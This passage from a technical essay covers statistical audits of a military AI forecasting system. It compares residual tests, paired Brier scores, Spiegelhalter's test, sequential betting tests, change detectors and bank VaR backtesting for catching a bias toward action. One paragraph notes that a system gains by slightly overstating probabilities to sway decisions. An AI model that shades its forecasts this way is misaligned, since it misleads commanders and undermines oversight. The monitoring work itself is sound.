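3. **Check the system's average score.** The auditor somehow knows that an unbiased forecaster would average 0.16 on these events. The system scores 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.1625 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

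If the auditor estimates the random variation from the data, each test needs about 6.18 × (standard deviation / difference)² forecasts, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

| Test | Difference to detect | Standard deviation | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0.05 | 0.4 | about 400 |
| Paired Brier scores, perfect reference | 0.0025 | 0.04 | about 1,600 |
| Average Brier score alone | 0.0025 | 0.2 | about 40,000 |

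The residual test needs slightly more forecasts, about 440, if the auditor instead calculates the variation from the forecast probabilities, because outcomes vary more at a 25% chance than at a 20% chance. Results are similar for log scores, which need about 1,700 forecasts for the paired comparison and 24,000 for the average alone.

The average score is inefficient because it includes all the luck in the outcomes, while the penalty from the bias is tiny. Pairing removes most of this luck, since both forecasters score badly when an unlikely event happens. The gap widens as the bias shrinks. Halving the bias to 2.5 points quadruples the number of forecasts that the first two tests need, but the third then needs about 770,000.

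### Why pairing still takes four times as many

For a lean of δ and a perfect reference, the paired difference in scores equals 2δ(m − y), where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts, here 22.5%. The system gets the better average score if more than 22.5% of the events happen, so comparing the scores amounts to a residual test against 22.5%. The true probability is five points below the system's forecast but only 2.5 points below the midpoint, and halving the difference quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

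The biased forecaster outscores the perfect one 37% of the time over 20 events, 26% over 100 and still about 10% over 400. A system that ranks first in a short tournament may therefore well have a directional bias that its rivals lack.

The usual paired test needs more forecasts because it tests a different hypothesis, that both forecasters are equally accurate. If the system's 25% were correct, the reference would score 0.0025 worse on average. An auditor who tests the paired difference against that expected gap is running the residual test, which needs a smaller sample. With log scores, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the same procedure is the most powerful test. The outcomes hold the same information in each case, but it is harder to decide which forecaster is better than to decide whether one of them is biased in one direction.

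A perfect reference doesn't exist in practice, and an auditor who had one could find the bias without any outcomes by comparing the system's forecasts with the reference's. The next table shows the results when the reference also has errors and the system still reports 25% instead of the correct 20%.

| Reference reports | Error of the reference | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4 points too high | 490 |
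| 20% | none | 1,600 |
| 17% | 3 points too low | 9,900 |
| 15% | 5 points too low | no number is enough |

The 24% reference reveals the system's bias faster than the perfect reference does, although it is nearly as biased as the system. The midpoint between it and the system's forecast is 24.5%, so the comparison is almost a residual test against 25%. An auditor could create such a reference without a second forecaster by lowering each of the system's forecasts by one percentage point. The 15% reference is as wrong as the system in the opposite direction, so the two have equal expected scores.

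Weighting the score towards the commander's threshold does not avoid this problem. If the system reports 62% when 57% is correct, and the threshold is 60%, the weighted comparison tests whether acting did worse than waiting, which depends on whether fewer than 60% of the operations succeed. The true probability is three points below that, so this test needs about 1,680 forecasts, compared with about 580 for the residual test. It does measure the harm to decisions more directly.

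### Foresight Arena's power analysis

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates sample sizes for a benchmark that compares AI agents with a prediction market. The agents forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where traders bet on events. An agent's edge is the amount by which its Brier score is lower than that of the market price. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved predictions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

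These figures assume that every event has a true probability of 50%, that the agent and the market always differ by 15 points, and that outcomes are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that outcomes may not be independent when several questions concern the same election. Under the first two assumptions, an edge of 0.02 means that the agent is within one point of the truth and the market is wrong by about 14 points, a much larger error than the lean in the commander's example. Detecting a score difference of 0.0025, the penalty for a five-point lean, would take about 22,000 predictions under all three assumptions, because the large disagreements between agent and market add noise to the comparison.

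Such comparisons are weak even with 350 predictions per agent. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, the three best agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically significant. These results come from a simulation that uses the names of real models only as placeholders, so they don't measure how well those models forecast. The paper's introduction, however, describes the results as coming from the live system.

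Comparing an agent's scores with a market's can also miss a bias that the two share. An agent that copies the market price has an edge of exactly zero on every question. If the market is biased, the agent is biased in the same direction, and the difference between their scores won't reveal it, however many outcomes are observed.

### Murphy's decomposition

An auditor can try to separate calibration from the rest of the score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. The auditor first groups together forecasts with the same probability, then scores two other sets of forecasts on the same events. One set replaces each forecast with the share of events that happened in its group. The other gives every event the same probability,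 equal to the overall share that happened. The parts are:

- **Reliability**, the original score minus the score of the corrected forecasts. It is zero if every group's forecast matches its share of events.
- **Resolution**, the score of the constant forecast minus the score of the corrected forecasts. It is high if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.
- **Uncertainty**, the score of the constant forecast, which depends only on the events.

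The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Suppose half of a system's forecasts are 25% and half are 65%, when the true probabilities are 20% and 60%. In a very large sample, reliability is 0.0025, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the score is 0.2025. The upward bias of five percentage points contributes 0.0025, about 1% of the score.

Reliability isolates the penalty for miscalibration, but like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, it squares the errors and so loses their direction. Chance also inflates it, as it does expected calibration error. With 200 forecasts in these two groups, an unbiased forecaster's reliability would average about 0.002, nearly as large as the effect of the lean. With ten groups, it would average about 0.01. Siegert notes that correcting each group separately causes problems when there are almost as many groups as forecasts. If forecasts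 within a group are similar but not identical, the three parts may also no longer add up to the score.

An auditor interested only in an overall bias could instead shift every forecast by the same amount. The best shift is the average residual, and it improves the average Brier score by exactly the square of that average. The score therefore adds no information beyond the residuals, and squaring hides the direction of the bias.

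### The blind spot in Spiegelhalter's test

Spiegelhalter's test uses the Brier score to test calibration formally, without a reference forecaster or grouped forecasts. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes it as a test of whether a Brier score is extreme. The test can miss a directional bias completely, although an auditor might reasonably choose it. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction.

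If a forecast p is correct, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Since y is always 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the difference between the actual and expected scores simplifies to

(p − y)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The test adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

Z = Σ(1 − 2p)(y − p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p)

The numerator is a sum of residuals, each multiplied by 1 − 2p. This weight is positive for forecasts below 50%, zero at 50% and negative above it. If every forecast is too high by δ, each residual averages −δ, and the numerator averages −δΣ(1 − 2p). When the forecasts are spread symmetrically around 50%, the weights add up to zero, so the numerator averages zero, as it would with no bias.

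For example, suppose half the forecasts are 30% and half are 70%. With a five-point lean, each 30% forecast lowers the numerator by an average of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and each 70% forecast raises it by the same amount. These effects cancel on average, so the test would flag the system only about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unbiased system, however many outcomes the auditor collected. The next table shows how quickly the test regains power as the mix becomes less balanced. The residual test needs about 520 forecasts in every row.

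| Share of forecasts at 70% (the rest at 30%) | Forecasts Spiegelhalter's test needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 520 |
| 90% | 810 |
| 70% | 3,250 |
| 60% | 13,000 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The cancellation occurs because the Brier score is the same whether a forecast is stated as a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. The score therefore can't show whether a forecast is too high or too low, only whether it is too extreme or not extreme enough. An upward bias makes forecasts of 70% too extreme and forecasts of 30% not extreme enough, and the two effects offset each other. Overconfidence makes both too extreme, so Spiegelhalter's test is well suited to finding it. The residual test is well suited to finding directional bias but not overconfidence.

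Even without cancellation, an auditor can misread the score. The system that reports 25% when 20% is correct has an expected Brier score of 0.1625, while a forecaster whose 25% forecasts were correct would expect 0.1875. The biased system gets the lower, better score because rarer events are easier to predict, so an auditor who investigated only unexpectedly bad scores would miss the bias.

Published comparisons have also found Spiegelhalter's test weak, though for other kinds of error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that when researchers deliberately spoiled a classifier's calibration, the test gave less significant results than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations (10,000 runs per scenario), Spiegelhalter's test almost never flagged a correct model, but it also missed real faults. Their models were fitted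 to the same outcomes used to test them, and fitting a logistic regression forces the residuals to add up to zero, so that result doesn't carry over to an AI system whose forecasts came before the outcomes.

### What scores are good for

Scores can reveal faults that a residual test can't. A forecaster who reports the overall success rate for every operation passes the residual test, but gets a worse score than one who can tell good plans from bad ones. Scores also penalise random errors. If a system's forecasts near 50% are each wrong by five points, half upwards and half downwards, a paired comparison with a perfect reference would detect this in about 2,500 forecasts, while the residual test would never detect it. A commander choosing between two systems should therefore compare their scores on the same questions.

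Proper scores also encourage honesty, but they only weakly discourage small exaggerations. Overstating a probability by five points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025, so a system that gained more than that from influencing the decision would do better to exaggerate. Auditors can also remove the incentive for honesty by rescaling the scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which express improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

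To find a directional bias, an auditor should test the residuals directly. Clinical researchers do a similar check, called calibration-in-the-large, by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. Brier's own paper shows why a score should be paired with such a check, using a table of 85 rain forecasts grouped by probability. Rain followed only 50% of the forecasts between 80% and 100%, and 40% of those between 60% and 79%. In every group except the lowest, it rained less often than the lowest probability in the range. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which the score alone could not have shown.

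## Monitoring forecasts as outcomes arrive

The tests so far assume that an auditor collects a planned number of resolved forecasts and tests them once. This is rarely practical for a live system, because collecting 618 outcomes could take over a decade and commanders rely on the system throughout. If its forecasts were ten points too high instead of five, about 155 outcomes would usually be enough to detect the bias, and waiting for the rest would do needless harm. The auditor may also want to test early because an operation has failed or a new model is about to arrive. But repeating an ordinary test whenever there is a reason to look raises the false-alarm rate.

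### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Suppose the auditor of an unbiased system computes the residual test's Z after 100 forecasts and again after 10,000. The first 100 outcomes make up only 1% of the later data, and the correlation between the two values of Z is 0.1. The second test therefore adds nearly another 5% chance of a false alarm.

The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's finding that testing accumulating data ten times raises a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. In a simulated trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing 100 times raised it to 37.6%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% with unlimited data. Repeated testing is nevertheless common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid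 Inference* (2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

A stricter significance threshold can correct for planned looks at the data. In McPherson's example, testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. But the auditor has to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows how many operations will resolve.

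### A bet against the forecaster

A betting test lets the auditor look after every outcome. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Before the outcome is known, choose a rival probability r for the event. An auditor who suspects that the system's forecast p is five points too high would choose r = p − 0.05.
2. If the event happens, multiply the capital by r/p. If it doesn't, multiply the capital by (1 − r)/(1 − p).
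3. Raise the alarm if the capital has reached 20. Otherwise, stake all of it on the next forecast.

The capital at any point is an e-value. The table shows six bets against forecasts of success.

| Forecast p | Rival r | Outcome | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | Failure | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 45% | Success | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 62% | 57% | Failure | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 65% | Success | 0.93 | 1.04 |
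| 50% | 45% | Failure | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 62% | 57% | Failure | 1.13 | 1.29 |

Four failures in six operations have raised the capital by only 29%, which is very weak evidence of bias.

If the forecast is correct, the event happens with probability p, and the average multiplier is

p · r/p + (1 − p) · (1 − r)/(1 − p) = r + (1 − r) = 1

The bet is therefore fair whatever rival the auditor chooses. If 1,000 auditors each monitor an unbiased system, starting with a capital of 1 and stopping if it reaches 20, fair bets keep their expected total at 1,000. Capital can't go below zero, so on average no more than 50 of them, or 5%, can ever reach 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the auditors look and however long they continue.

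The auditor can change r from one forecast to the next based on earlier outcomes, but must not choose r after seeing that forecast's outcome, or rearrange past forecasts into a more profitable order. Henzi and colleagues show that the guarantee doesn't require independent outcomes, as long as each forecast is correct given everything that came before it.

### How long the alarm takes

Suppose the system reports 50% for every operation and the true probability is 45%. An auditor who bets on 45% multiplies the capital by 0.9 after each success and 1.1 after each failure. Its logarithm grows on average by

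0.45 · log 0.9 + 0.55 · log 1.1 = 0.0050

per forecast. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the alarm takes about 600 forecasts on average. The time varies widely. Half of all alarms come within about 460 forecasts, but one in ten takes more than 1,200.

The residual test has 80% power at 618 forecasts. By then, the betting test has raised the alarm about 65% of the time, and it needs about 870 forecasts to reach 80%. At 618 forecasts, the residual test flags the system if there are 288 successes or fewer, while the betting auditor's capital is at least 20 only if there are 278 or fewer. The betting test has a stricter threshold because the auditor can look at the results at any time. Being able to do so also lets the auditor find large biases early. If the true probability is 40%, the same bets on 45% raise the alarm after about 200 forecasts on average.

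Sequential tests can even need less data than fixed-sample tests. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls it a myth that having to allow for many looks at the data makes them less effective. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s uses the same capital but also clears the system if the capital falls low enough. With an alarm at 16 and clearance at 0.21, it has roughly a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. It needs about 380 forecasts on average if the system has the five-point lean and about 270 if it is unbiased. However, it stops after clearing a system, so it would miss a bias that appeared later.

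### Guessing the wrong bias

The auditor doesn't know the true probability and may choose a poor rival. The next table continues the example in which the reported probability is 50% and the true probability is 45%, using large-sample approximations.

| Rival r | Average growth in log capital | Forecasts for an 80% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 0.0038 | 1,070 |
| 45% | 0.0050 | 870 |
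| 42.5% | 0.0037 | 1,150 |
| 40% | −0.0001 | 4,000 |
| 55% | −0.0151 | no number is enough |

The logarithm of the capital is the system's total log score minus the rival's, so it tends to grow only if the rival's forecasts are better than the system's. A rival forecast of 40% is as wrong as the system's, in the opposite direction, so an alarm depends on a chance run of failures. Assuming too small a bias is therefore safer than assuming too large a one. An auditor who guesses the wrong direction and bets on 55% has less than one chance in 8,000 of ever raising the alarm.

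The auditor can also divide the initial capital among several rivals, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. If five rivals get equal shares, the total is always at least a fifth of what the best one would have earned with all the capital, so the split delays the alarm by at most about 320 forecasts when one of the rivals is right. An equal split between two rivals, one betting on overstatement and the other on understatement, delays it by about 140 forecasts.

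### Learning the bet from past outcomes

The auditor can estimate the rival forecast from data instead of guessing it. In their betting version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, Henzi and colleagues apply isotonic regression to a random half of the resolved forecasts, use the resulting estimates as rival forecasts in bets on the other half, and average the final capital over many random splits.

In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 calibrated forecasts, this test raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 6.2% for the classical test. It had less power, mostly because it had to estimate the bet. When Henzi and colleagues used the true probabilities as rivals, the two tests had about the same power. On the Taiwanese credit card data, the original model gave an e-value of 7 × 10²⁸, overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. After correction by isotonic regression, the e-value was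 20.04, barely enough for an alarm, and other random splits gave values from about 16 to 27.

That test is for a fixed batch of forecasts. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes tests in which the auditor updates the bet after every outcome. They cover forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as temperature. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the distribution. The auditor bets on the parts where past outcomes have fallen too often.

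In simulations with 360 forecasts, the betting tests had about as much power overall as classical tests when the auditor stopped at the first alarm, but less when the auditor considered only the final capital. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether data follow a given distribution, was better at finding bias, while the betting tests were better at finding forecasts that were too wide or too narrow.

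Wind forecasts for the German town of Schwerin show why the highest capital reached matters. By the end of 2011, the capital had passed ten million. The bias then changed direction, the bets began to lose, and the capital ended close to zero. Over the whole period the errors looked almost balanced. The alarm was still valid, because if the forecasts had been calibrated, the capital would have had at most a one in ten million chance of ever getting that high. In the 50% example, a reversal of the bias would destroy capital three times as fast as the original bias built it up, so 200 forecasts could wipe out the gains from 600. An auditor should record an alarm when it happens and not treat a later fall in capital as proof that the system is unbiased.

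### Estimating the bias at any time

An alarm doesn't tell the auditor how large the bias is. For that, the auditor can use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that have a 95% chance of all being correct at once. The simplest method in Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, can be adapted to residuals. After n forecasts, the interval for the average bias so far extends on each side of the estimate by

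√((n/4 + ρ) · log((n/4 + ρ) / (0.05²ρ))) / n

where the auditor chooses ρ in advance to make the interval narrow at a particular sample size. The table uses ρ = 20, which suits about 600 forecasts.

| Resolved forecasts | Ordinary 95% interval near 50% | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±17.5 points |
| 618 | ±3.9 points | ±6.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±3.5 points |

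Choe and Ramdas used scores to compare FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had a better average Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the confidence sequence took about 10,000 games to show a lasting advantage. The middle of that range is about how much a forecaster's Brier score worsens when its probabilities are consistently four percentage points too high or too low.

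A confidence sequence estimates the average over time, whereas an alarm from the betting test means only that some of the forecasts were biased. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on other days. A powerful test would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is better on average. An auditor who wants to know whether a system has leaned towards action overall should therefore report a confidence sequence alongside any alarm.

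### Late outcomes and revised forecasts

A system may issue several more forecasts before the first one resolves. If their outcomes could be related, multiplying all the bets together is no longer safe. Arnold and colleagues therefore split the forecasts into separate accounts. If three more forecasts are always issued before an outcome arrives, the auditor uses four accounts, each with every fourth forecast, and averages the highest capital each has reached. The alarm threshold rises from 20 to about 75, and each account receives only a quarter of the outcomes. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) often found weaker evidence when they applied this method to forecasts made further ahead.

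When a system updates its forecast for one operation on ten successive days, all ten forecasts share one outcome, and the auditor can't count it ten times. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson, 2026) proposes a test for such sequences, which earlier research had largely neglected.

### When a new model replaces the old one

Under the Pentagon strategy that Kane and Chaudhry describe, a model may be replaced long before 600 of its forecasts have resolved. The auditor can carry the same betting capital over to the next model, and the 5% guarantee still holds for the whole series of models. Grob and colleagues did this with inflation models re-estimated every month. For one model of euro-area inflation, the capital stayed near 1 for most of the period after 2010, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about ten million. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov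 test on the full sample did not detect a problem. These results are evidence about the forecasting procedure, not about any one month's version of the model.

Carrying the capital over makes sense if successive models are likely to share a bias, for example because developers trained them on the same exaggerated reports. But it can raise the false-alarm rate for a new model that doesn't share the bias. If the capital is at 15 when the new model starts, an unbiased model has up to a 75% chance of triggering the alarm, because the capital has to grow by only a third to reach 20. An auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate for the new model has to restart the capital at 1.

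Restarting discards evidence. An auditor who restarts with a capital of 10 needs about 460 forecasts with a five-point lean to rebuild it. Suppose developers replace the model after every 200 resolved forecasts, and every version has that lean. An auditor who never restarts has about an 85% chance of an alarm within 1,000 forecasts. An auditor who restarts with each version has about a 12% chance per version, and about a 47% chance over all five. If each version lasts only 100 forecasts, the chance per version falls to about 1%.

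The auditor can also do both, by putting half the initial capital in an account that continues across versions and using the other half to test one new model from its first forecast. This delays the alarm by at most about 140 forecasts compared with putting everything in the better account. Testing many versions separately delays detection more. If the auditor plans for ten versions and divides the capital equally among them, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, but catching a five-point lean in any one version takes about 1,070 of its forecasts on average.

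Developers may also change a model without telling the auditor. *E-detectors* (2022) handles this by starting a new bet at every forecast, so that some bets contain only data from after the change. The auditor can add up the capital from all these bets or use a version based on their maximum, as described in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026). Each new bet adds 1 to the expected total for an unbiased system, so if the alarm is set at a total of 1,000, such a system will go at least 1,000 forecasts on average before a false alarm. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. *E-detectors* notes that under the stricter guarantee, the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

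## Rare events and the lessons of bank backtesting

Some of the forecasts that matter most to a commander concern unlikely events, such as an ambush on a convoy or a strike that hits a hospital. A system biased towards action would understate these risks. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 2% is an error of only one percentage point, but disasters will happen twice as often as forecast. This bias takes a long time to detect because the events rarely happen, and a single non-event reveals very little about whether the forecast was too low.

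Banks have faced this problem since the 1990s. Regulators make them forecast rare trading losses and backtest the forecasts, which means checking them against known outcomes.

### Counting events instead of forecasts

If a system gives each of 900 independent events a 1% chance, it implies that about nine will happen. The Poisson distribution describes how such a total varies when each event is unlikely. If the expected total is m, the chance of exactly k events is

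P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

With m = 9, the chance of 15 or more events is 4.1%, and the chance of 14 or more is 7.4%, so an auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% flags the system at 15. If the true probability is 2%, the expected total is 18, and the same formula gives a 79% chance of reaching 15. About 900 forecasts therefore meet the usual standard. The earlier sample-size formula, which is less accurate for small probabilities, would have suggested about 610, but a test with that many forecasts has only 68% power.

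The reported probability affects the result only through m, the number of events expected from the forecasts. If the system reports 0.1% and the truth is 0.2%, the auditor still needs nine expected events, but that now takes 9,000 forecasts. If the forecasts differ, the auditor can add up the reported probabilities. For example, 450 forecasts of 1% and 90 forecasts of 5% also make nine expected events.

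Smaller errors take far more data. The variance of a Poisson total equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √m if the forecasts are correct and √(rm) if events happen r times as often as reported. The difference between the two averages, (r − 1)m, has to cover 1.645 of the first standard deviation and 0.842 of the second, which gives

√m ≈ (1.645 + 0.842√r) / (r − 1)

For a true probability of 1.25%, r is 1.25 and the approximation gives an m of 107. Adding up the exact Poisson probabilities gives 111, with an alarm at 129 events. The approximation is less accurate for small totals, so the table uses the exact probabilities.

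| True probability when the system reports 1% | Expected events, according to the reports | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 300 |
| 2% | 9 | 900 |
| 1.5% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1.25% | 111 | 11,100 |

### When nothing has happened

An auditor may have no events to count. If the true probability is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so after n trials without an event, the auditor can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. After 60 convoy runs without an ambush, the upper limit is 5% per run. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without an ambush.

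Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the risk can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a planner enters 5% for the quiet road and so chooses another road on which long records show a 3% ambush rate. The convoy has probably been sent down the more dangerous road. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can backfire in this way, and recommends a Bayesian estimate that draws on whatever else is known about the risk. After 60 quiet runs, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different average probabilities, 1.6% and 0.8%.

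A run of forecasts without an attack can also show that a system exaggerates the threat, but seldom quickly. If the system reports a 4% chance of attack each time, 74 forecasts without an attack are enough to reject its reports at the 5% level, because 0.96^74 is just under 5%. But if the true probability is 2%, all 74 forecasts will pass without an attack only 22% of the time. The figure is about the same whenever a system doubles a small probability, because halving that probability raises the chance of no attacks to roughly its square root, and the square root of 5% is 22%.

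To reach 80% power, the auditor has to collect about 490 forecasts and flag the system if 12 or fewer attacks happen, when the reported probabilities imply nearly 20. Exaggerated risk is harder to detect than understated risk because fewer events happen. If a system reports 1%, the auditor needs about 1,950 forecasts to detect a true rate of 0.5%, compared with 900 to detect a true rate of 2%.

### How banks test forecasts of rare losses

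Banks express the risk of their trading as value-at-risk, or VaR. Campbell's Federal Reserve paper *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005) defines it as the loss that a bank expects to exceed only a stated fraction of the time. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 1% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Regulators usually call this the 99% VaR. It is a probabilistic forecast in which the probability stays fixed at 1% and the bank adjusts the size of the loss each day to match. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception.

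The best-known backtest comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It needs only the number of days, n, the number of exceptions, x, and the claimed probability, p:

LR = 2 · log[((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))^(n−x) · ((x/n)/p)^x]

The expression inside the logarithm is how many times more probable the observed count would be if the true exception rate were the observed rate, x/n, instead of the claimed one. LR is zero when the two rates match and grows as the observed rate moves further above or below the claimed one. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of about 5% rejects the model when LR exceeds 3.84. Over 250 days, roughly a year of trading, with a claimed rate of 1%, six exceptions give an LR of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the auditor rejects the model at seven.

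This test often misses serious errors. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that if a bank's losses exceed its VaR 3% of the time, the test has only a 65% chance of detecting the problem with one year of data, and about a 90% chance with two. Campbell ties the 65% to a cut-off of eight exceptions, though it fits a cut-off of seven. If exceptions happen 2% of the time, the chance of detection with one year of data is only about 24%. The missed errors are also large in money terms. A bank that reports its 3% VaR in place of its 1% VaR sets aside 20% too little capital if its trading results follow a normal distribution. The shortfall is 27% in Campbell's example of a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme losses are more common.

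Kupiec's test is even worse at detecting overstated risk. *Testing the test* (Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti, 2016), a Bank of England staff blog post, simulated models that put the volatility of returns up to 30% too low or too high. The test was less likely to reject the models that overstated volatility, and the gap grew with shorter samples and more extreme VaR levels. With 250 days and a claimed exception rate of 0.5%, even a year with no exceptions gives an LR of only 2.5, so the test can't reject any model for having too few. Fat-tailed returns made the test miss more errors of both kinds.

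Kupiec's test also ignores the order of the exceptions. A model that reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile may have the right number of exceptions over several years, but all of them in a few bad weeks. Campbell describes a test by Peter Christoffersen that checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another one.

### The Basel traffic lights

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned this kind of counting into an international rule for banks. Under the current version, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count exceptions to a bank's 99% one-day VaR over the past 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital the bank must hold depends partly on a multiplier, which is 1.50 in the green zone, rises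 from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. Supervisors may also forbid a bank in the red zone to use its model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these boundaries. The next table totals them by zone.

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
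| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as it claims has a 44% chance of a green result. This follows from the Poisson calculation, since a 250-day window has only 2.5 expected exceptions and detecting a doubling takes an expected count of nine. Even a bank with a perfect model has a 68% chance of at least one amber result over ten separate years.

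The Basel Committee conceded in 1996 that no cut-off could catch all the bad models without also raising false alarms about many good ones, but it preferred an imperfect rule to leaving everything to supervisors' judgement. It created an amber zone, in which the burden is on the bank to show that its model is sound. Penalties in this zone rise in steps, so one unlucky day can't change the outcome by much.

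The limits for individual trading desks are looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. A desk whose true exception rate is five times the claimed 1% would stay within that limit 52% of the time. The rule therefore also sets a limit of 30 exceptions at the 97.5% level, where exceptions are more common.

### Why exceedances are the effective sample size

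Supervisors and banks may also want to know which of two models is better. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that this comparison also depends on the number of exceptions ("exceedances" in the paper).

Suppose model A puts the 1% VaR at $9 million every day and model B puts it at $10 million. A is less conservative because it implies less risk. The standard score for such forecasts is the quantile score, where lower is better. Leaving out a term that is the same for both models, each model's daily score is 1% of its VaR plus any amount by which the loss exceeds the VaR. When the loss is below $9 million, A scores $90,000 and B scores $100,000, so A does better by $10,000. When the loss is $10 million or more, A's excess is $1 million larger than B's, so its score is $990,000 worse. If losses never fall between $9 million and $10 million, A is the better model only if losses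 of $10 million or more happen on fewer than one day in a hundred.

The $10,000 that A gets on a quiet day is known before trading starts, so only days with exceedances can provide evidence about which model is better. Coelho proves that this holds in general for forecasts of extreme quantiles and for prediction intervals. At the 97.5% level, a calibrated model has only about six exceedances in a 250-day window.

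The paper also proves that no cleverer test can escape this limit. For some pairs of forecasts, any test that wrongly favours either answer at most a fraction ε of the time needs at least

T ≥ τ(1 − τ) · (H²/Δ²) · log(1/(4ε))

days, where τ is the probability of an exceedance, H is the distance between the two forecasts, and Δ is the true difference in average score. The proof uses an example in which the loss is either small or exactly equal to the higher forecast, so the choice between the models comes down to whether the rare loss has probability τ or slightly more. In the case of models A and B, if $10 million losses happen on 2% of days, Δ is $10,000 and the minimum is about 160 days with ε at 5%. This is a floor and not a practical sample size, which the Poisson calculation puts at 900. Both scale in the same way. For a VaR at the 0.1% level and a true rate of 0.2%, the floor rises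 to 1,600 days, but the expected number of exceedances in that time stays the same.

Coelho constructs a confidence sequence that achieves the same scaling, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. It estimates the random variation only from days on which the score difference differs from its known value. In simulations that compared an exact prediction interval with one that was too narrow, the median number of misses before the method distinguished them stayed between 191 and 237, whether the intervals were meant to miss 20% of outcomes or 0.5%. At the 0.5% level, a method that allowed for the whole range of possible score differences needed 50 to 73 times as many forecasts. The simple confidence sequence for residuals described earlier has a similar weakness, because it allows for a variance of 1/4 in every outcome, which is about right near 50% but 25 times too large for a 1% event.

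### How quiet periods favour the less cautious forecaster

Economists usually compare forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in scores by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. The test works well when exceedances are plentiful but can strongly favour the wrong model when they are scarce.

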